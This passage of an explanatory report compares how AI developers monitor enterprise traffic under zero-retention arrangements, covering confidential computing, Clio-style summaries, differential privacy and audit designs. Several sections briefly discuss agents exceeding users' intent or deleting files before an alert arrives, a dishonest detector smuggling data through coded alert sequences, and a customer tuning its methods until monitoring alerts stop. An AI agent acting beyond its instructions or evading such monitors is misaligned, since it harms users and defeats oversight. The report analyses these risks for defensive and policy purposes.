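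OpenAI did not follow Anthropic, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing and said it would keep offering zero retention for its most advanced models. Bloomberg reported the next day that Anthropic planned to soften its rule. On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. Its discussions included every US bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide.

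Anthropic still requires at least 30 days' data retention by default for some models, although Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, describes the September announcement as a retreat after pushback from enterprises. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the requirement to six models, including Fable 5.2, released in November. Eligible customers may use the three Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications until they can move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November.

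### One prompt's route through each system

Suppose the bank adopts Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with its own storage and its own keys, both of which are optional. A programmer's prompt then takes this route:

1. The model answers, and classifiers check the exchange as it happens.
2. The system writes the prompt and the response to the bank's cloud storage, encrypted with the bank's key. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy.
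3. Monitoring software reads a rolling window of the stored traffic. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen keys, and agents that go beyond what their users intended.
4. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses.
5. The bank's security staff collect the case and look up the conversations in their own storage.

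On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data stays in its systems, according to Pogorelec.

OpenAI's system works similarly up to the point where it raises an alert. In one version, the customer stores the content. In another, which OpenAI was still developing in August, OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys that the customer controls. The clearest difference is that OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account.

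| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | With Anthropic or the cloud company | In the customer's cloud storage, if the customer chooses | In the customer's storage, or encrypted with OpenAI |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company, or the customer by option | The customer, by option | The customer |
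| What reads all the content | Automated classifiers | Automated monitoring over a rolling window | Automated monitoring across related requests |
| What the customer receives | No routine alert described | A Safety Case without prompts or responses | The full alert |
| What the developer's staff receive | Flagged conversations | No content; flags go directly to the customer | Category and severity |
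| Who investigates | Anthropic's approved reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff; OpenAI decides on enforcement |
| Evidence for an appeal | The flagged conversation | The customer's own records | Whatever the customer chooses to share |

According to an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed in August because Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate cases, while OpenAI wanted customers to hold the cases and the supplier to hold the alerts. Anthropic moved most of the way to OpenAI's position with its September announcement. The analyst added that zero retention shifts the work of investigation to the customer without reducing it.

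A short alert can leave a customer with much of the work of investigating. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a related system, which checks whether agents are following their users' instructions. Its alerts give a broad category, such as a possibly unintended data transfer, and identifiers for the request and the response. They also have a field for the reason, but OpenAI leaves it blank for requests with zero retention. The customer must then match the identifiers to its own records to find out what happened. If it kept no records, it knows only that something may have gone wrong. The monitor also works after the fact, so an agent may have deleted a file before anyone receives the alert.

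The monitoring software has to decrypt prompts to analyse them, so the developer's systems can read the data even with "customer-controlled keys". Under OpenAI's general instructions for customer-held keys, the customer keeps the master key in its own cloud account and gives OpenAI permission to use it. If Private Safety Processing works the same way, OpenAI's software can read whatever the permission covers until the customer withdraws it, but a thief who copies only the encrypted files could not read them.

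It is also unclear how long customers must keep the data under Anthropic's new system. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that customers could follow their own retention policies. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reported that the 30-day requirement would stay and only the storage location would change. If a customer deleted its prompts after a day, the software would have very little to compare.

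### The stolen key again

Under plain zero retention, only the thief who stole the bank's key would have a complete record of the thief's prompts. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards should save those prompts to the bank's storage, because they arrive under the bank's key. The bank could then read them, work out which firms the thief had attacked and warn those firms. In this respect the new system is safer than zero retention, and the developer's staff still read none of the prompts.

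For the bank's programmers, this arrangement is worse than zero retention. Their employer now has a searchable store of everything they asked the model, which it may never have kept before. A manager could use it to see who was looking for another job or asking about an illness. The store exists because of a safety rule, but the bank's policies and employment law determine who may search it. This is new collection in the sense used earlier, even though the developer collects less.

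The bank also decides whether to warn the victims, a decision Anthropic's reviewers would otherwise have made. Under the June rule, reviewers who found the attack could have warned them. A bank whose key was stolen may prefer to say nothing publicly, because a warning would reveal its own security failure.

### Exceptions in the contracts

Anthropic reserves the right to modify or withdraw its temporary zero-retention option, including in response to misuse. OpenAI may tell a customer in writing that some models no longer qualify for zero retention. It then uses a mode called Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, which keeps that customer's content in encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI's software can analyse the content, but its staff may not review it "unless required by applicable law".

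That exception implies that OpenAI could make the content readable if the law required it, perhaps with the customer's help. The August preview promised stronger protection for data on OpenAI's servers, because staff would have no copy of the keys. The documentation refers customers to a technical white paper for details. It also says that, for one of OpenAI's interfaces, the company may retain flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review, so an innocent customer's prompts could enter the store without triggering an alert.

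OpenAI also keeps the two exceptions described earlier, for flagged content from customers it is investigating for severe risks and for images that may show child sexual abuse.

Neither scheme covers consumers. OpenAI's zero-retention controls do not apply to its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and Anthropic keeps its usual retention for Free, Pro and Max. A bank whose lawyers negotiate for it can therefore keep its prompts from the developer's staff, while someone who asks the same model about a miscarriage on a personal account cannot. This protection depends on bargaining power rather than on how sensitive the text is, though consumer chats may well be more intimate than business prompts.

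### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is a victim, as with a stolen key, or when one employee misuses the model, but it fails when the whole organisation is involved. A front company that uses Claude to plan attacks would receive the Safety Case about itself and learn which behaviour had triggered it. It could then change its methods until the alerts stopped.

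Eligibility checks reduce this risk, since a criminal group would find it hard to pass as a regulated bank. They would do less against a genuine company that resells access or has a state-sponsored group among its clients. Anthropic's September report describes a covert platform that reached Claude through an intermediary with zero retention. Such an intermediary might have a commercial reason to ignore an alert.

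Both developers still have some ways to act. Live classifiers can block individual requests, and OpenAI can act on an alert's category and severity without seeing the text. But a severity score is weak evidence for closing the account of a hospital or a power company, and the customer can say the alert was false. OpenAI could ask to see the conversations, but the customer may refuse, and an honest customer bound by client confidentiality might be as likely to refuse as a guilty one.

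A developer could require customers to acknowledge a severe alert within a day and suspend the key if nobody replied. That would deal with neglect, which METR's stolen key suggests is common even among experts. It would not catch a customer who replied promptly and lied, so the contract could also name an outside reviewer, bound by the customer's confidentiality rules, who would read the flagged conversations and tell the developer only whether the alert was correct. This would expose the conversations to one more reader, but only in disputed cases.

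### Links between customers

OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks that require monitoring over time. This coordination is harder to monitor if each customer's prompts are in a different store under a different key, because software run for the bank cannot compare the bank's prompts with an insurer's.

A thief who has stolen keys from three firms could send a third of an attack through each. Software that analysed all three streams together might recognise the attack, but three separate monitors would each process only a fragment, and none would raise an alert if no fragment was suspicious enough. If all three monitors raised alerts, OpenAI would receive three signals of the same category at about the same time, which might prompt a closer look.

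The developer can still compare metadata, which zero retention does not cover. Metadata would reveal the connection if the thief used one network address for all three keys, but if each key had a different address, only the text of the prompts could link them. Sun and colleagues showed that even with a complete history, text does not reliably reveal such links, so separate storage loses less than it first appears to. The loss is greatest for near-identical prompts sent from many accounts, which would be easy to match in one central store.

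### Can outsiders check?

Customers have usually had to trust a provider's promise of zero data retention. In *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, Kang (2026) points out that such a promise states a policy but gives users no evidence that the software enforces it.

In November 2026 the security company Dragos published a test of such promises. It sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services over several months. Each contained a unique web address and a fake key to an empty Amazon account, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). If anyone tried the key, Dragos could tell which prompt it came from. At least three providers showed signs of a breach. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that the theft of prompts went on for months.

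Kang reports that some of the affected requests had specified zero retention. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, removed three of them and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (the addresses at which a provider offers a particular model). OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) explains that some of those removals were precautions. The tests found no breach of OpenRouter itself.

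An attempt to use a fake key is strong evidence that somebody read the prompt containing it. But a provider could store every prompt for years without anyone trying the keys, so a lack of attempts is much weaker evidence that the prompts were deleted. The method also cannot distinguish a provider that broke its promise to delete prompts after processing from one that kept it while an intruder copied prompts as they arrived.

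With the designs from Anthropic and OpenAI, customers would have to verify what the monitoring software does as well as what the company stores. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* criticized both companies for publishing neither an independent audit nor their criteria for judging activity unsafe. OpenAI's white paper and Anthropic's beta have since added detail, but these are the companies' own descriptions of their systems, not independent audits.

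### Confidential computing

Encryption normally protects data while it is stored or sent over a network. But to process a prompt, a computer has to decrypt it in memory, where the machine's operator could read it. Confidential computing prevents this by processing the prompt in a protected area of the hardware, often called a trusted execution environment, whose memory the operator cannot read.

The user also needs proof that the protected area is running the right program, which the hardware provides through remote attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip. The chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with this key. The user's device then checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. If both checks pass, the device encrypts the prompt so that only that protected area can read it.

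jer and extro (2026), in *confidential processing*, describe how their journal app does this before it sends any text to a rented machine. It checks signed evidence from the AMD processor, a fresh statement of what the machine loaded when it started, and separate evidence from the Nvidia chip. It refuses processors with outdated firmware (built-in software). The expected values are part of the open-source app on the user's device, so the company cannot change them without releasing a new version. If any check fails, the app sends nothing.

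Larger companies are selling products based on the same idea. In September 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere introduced confidential computing for its Model Vault service, so that neither Cohere nor the cloud company could see customers' data. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to publish the software that serves the model, so that independent auditors can check that it does not log or export anything. Auditors need the code to know what the program does, because attestation would prove only that it had not changed.

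Speed is no longer a serious objection. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu et al., 2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical requests to a language model, and almost none for large models with long texts. Physical attacks are a greater weakness. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 can read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The attack extracted secret keys from protected areas on both Intel and AMD processors, and the Intel keys could be used to forge attestations. It requires physical access to the server, so a data centre's owner could carry it out but a remote hacker could not.

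In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for EFF, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) doubt that protected hardware on a company's servers resolves the conflict between private messaging and AI features. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's private infrastructure team, argues that confidential computing on such hardware, with attestation, can support strong safety checks without routine human access, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges.

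Updates are difficult because misuse changes. A developer may want to add a detection rule within hours, and each new version has a new hash that users would have to accept. It also cannot publish its detection rules without helping attackers to avoid them. It could instead publish a fixed outer program that limits what the secret detector can send out. Suppose the outer program allows 20 categories and four levels of severity. An alert then has 80 possible values, which can carry only:

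log₂ 80 ≈ 6.3 bits

A single alert can carry less than one ordinary character of text. But a dishonest detector could use a series of alerts as a code, and 1,000 of them could carry nearly 800 characters. The outer program would therefore need to limit the number of alerts as well as the size of each one. Outsiders could verify both limits without learning the detector's rules.

### Summaries of groups of chats

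Staff who look for new kinds of misuse do not always need to know what one person wrote. In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system that summarises what large numbers of people use Claude for. A model first summarises each conversation by a few attributes, such as its topic and language. Software then converts the summaries to embeddings and groups similar ones. A model writes a title and description for each group, leaving out personal details, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. Clio drops groups with too few users, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

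Anthropic tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial chats whose topics it knew, and Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. Anthropic also used Clio for safety work, and in one case found a network of accounts that were using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. The overall pattern broke the rules, although no single conversation did. Clio also showed that other safeguards had wrongly flagged people asking for help with a CV or a fantasy game.

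Anthropic then removed the spam accounts, which means it could trace a group back to its members. Clio therefore limits what staff see while they explore, but investigators, thieves and courts could still access the original conversations. Anthropic also excluded customers with zero-retention agreements from the analysis because it had none of their conversations stored to summarise.

The summaries can leak too. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes an attack in which someone adds chats to a Clio-like system, written so that the system groups them with a target's chat. In a test on made-up medical conversations, an attacker who knew only a person's basic demographics and one symptom could recover the medical history from the published summaries in 39% of cases. The model that checked for private information often missed the leak. The practical risk is probably lower, because the test used a reconstruction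 of Clio and made-up patients, and the real system's outputs are mostly internal. But the result shows that instructing a model to leave out private details does not guarantee that it will.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does offer a guarantee, and a mathematical one. It limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result. For every possible result:

P(result with one person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result with different data in its place)

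The number ε (epsilon) sets how strong the protection is. When it is close to zero, the two probabilities are almost equal, so the result reveals almost nothing about any one person. When ε is 1, a result can be up to e ≈ 2.7 times as likely with one person's data as with someone else's.

A company can meet this standard for a count by adding random noise. With ε = 1, the noise in a count of people is typically one or two. In the earlier example, the manager singled out the one Mac user on the legal team. If the dashboard counted people and added noise, the true answers of one for the team and zero for its Windows users could both appear as one, so the manager could not be sure that the person counted was the Mac user. A company-wide total of 5,000 would hardly change. The protection weakens with repeated questions because the values of ε add up. Ten answers at ε = 1 can reveal as much as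 one answer at ε = 10.

A regulator could safely receive monthly totals of flagged accounts in this form. But the technique cannot find a single malicious account, because its purpose is to make the result nearly the same whoever is in the data. Suppose a detector had to satisfy the rule for each account with ε = 1, and it caught 90% of malicious accounts. It would stay silent about the other 10%. The rule would then allow it to stay silent about at most 27% of innocent accounts:

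10% × 2.72 ≈ 27%

It would have to wrongly flag the remaining 73%. To catch 90% of malicious accounts at the false-positive rate of 0.01% used earlier, e^ε would have to be at least 9,000, which requires an ε of about 9.1. At that level, the privacy guarantee is very weak. Differential privacy therefore suits reports about misuse, but detecting malicious accounts requires a different privacy protection.

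### Access logs and tiers of access

Logging each time someone opens a conversation can discourage staff from looking without a reason, provided they cannot edit the log. Chained hashes can help prevent edits, but somebody also has to read the entries. American police had to state a reason for each number-plate search, yet officers repeatedly entered "LOL" before reporters examined the logs.

Outsiders need different amounts of detail, and tiered access gives each group only what its task requires. The EU's Digital Services Act already has a version of this for large online platforms, whose data researchers can request after a national authority has vetted them. For AI monitoring, the tiers might look like this:

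| Who | What they could receive | What they could check |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Noisy totals of alerts and bans by category | Whether misuse is growing |
| Vetted researchers | Approved queries in a secure system, with only totals leaving it | Which kinds of misuse the detectors miss |
| Auditors | The monitoring software, the access log and results of planted tests | Whether the company keeps its promises |
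| A regulator | Records of a named case, with legal authority | Whether the company handled the case lawfully |

Auditors could learn a lot about the monitoring system without using any real customer's text. They could open 200 accounts, imitate known attacks and count the alerts. If the system flagged 180 of the accounts, its true detection rate for those attacks would probably be between about 85% and 94%. Auditors could also plant fake keys in their prompts, as Dragos did, to look for leaks.

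Researchers have more to lose from the new designs. Strauss and colleagues want developers to let outsiders study their records, but a developer cannot share customer prompts that it does not hold. A researcher would have to ask hundreds of banks and hospitals for them separately. Research on how people use models at work may then depend on summaries that the developer's own software produces. Giving researchers text with the names removed would not be safe, since AI agents have already identified scientists from interviews that Anthropic released that way.

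### Which threats each technique addresses

| Technique | Provider's staff | Hackers | Courts | A new purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's own storage and keys | Strong, if the software returns only short alerts | One break-in exposes one customer, but some customers have weak security | A court can order the customer to hand over the data | Little |
| Confidential computing | Strong, if users check the attestation | Strong against remote attacks, weaker against physical ones | The provider has no readable text, but a court might order a software change | Only if users can detect new rules |
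| Group summaries | Partial | None for the original chats | None for the original chats | Little |
| Differential privacy | Strong for published totals | Strong for published totals, none for the raw data | The same | Prevents the totals from singling out a person |
| Tamper-evident access logs | Deters and exposes snooping | May help to trace a break-in | None | May reveal it afterwards |
| Tiered access | Little | Fewer outside copies to steal | None | Conditions bind each recipient |

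Courts are the hardest threat to assess for customer-held storage. In US lawsuits, a party must produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control". An opponent could argue that a developer controls a customer's store if its software can read it at any time. The developer would answer that it may use the data only for monitoring and cannot export it. No court has decided this question for these systems. Text encrypted on OpenAI's own servers is more exposed, because a judge could at least order OpenAI to preserve it, as one did with deleted chats in 2025.

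### Adding a new target

Nothing in this technology limits the software to looking for weapons and stolen keys. A developer could add a rule for copyright infringement, leaked government documents or plans for a strike. The prompts would stay in the bank's storage under the bank's key, no employee would read them, and the alert would still contain only a category and a severity. Every statement about staff access would remain true, even though the purpose of the monitoring had changed. This would be function creep in Koops's sense, and it would be especially hard to notice because nothing would look different from outside.

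Automatic review may even make such a change easier. A company that relies on human reviewers has to hire and train more of them to look for something new, and some may object or talk to a journalist, as contractors who listened to voice assistant recordings did. Software can apply a new rule to every customer overnight. Automation protects users from human reviewers, but it also leaves fewer people who might report the change.

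Apple faced this objection in 2021, when it proposed that iPhones compare photos with hashes of known child abuse images before uploading the photos to its cloud service. Apple's staff would have seen nothing until an account passed a threshold of matches. Critics said that a government could order Apple to add other images to the list, such as political posters, and that users could not tell from a hash what it matched. Apple promised to refuse such orders, but dropped the plan in December 2022. It later gave a similar reason, that scanning for one kind of content could open the way to bulk surveillance.

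AI developers have a better case in one respect, since they already process every prompt on their own servers and some live checks are unavoidable. But their classifiers are harder to inspect than a list of hashes, because a hash matches one known image, while a classifier for "extremism" could cover anything its makers trained it on.

Anthropic has usefully committed not to train models or classifiers on the monitored data, and it has named the main kinds of misuse it looks for. A stronger limit would be a contract that lists every category and requires the developer to give customers notice, and a right to leave, before adding one. With confidential computing, the developer could also publish a hash of each version of the rules in a public log that nobody can edit. Customers' software would not release the key to any version missing from the log, so the developer could not secretly apply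 special rules to one customer.

Anyone reading a public log could see that the rules had changed, but not whether the change was acceptable. An auditor who could read the rules would have to judge whether a new version still matched the published categories. A government could also order a developer to add a category and forbid the developer to tell anyone. The auditor might then be the only outsider able to notice, but the same order could apply to the auditor too.
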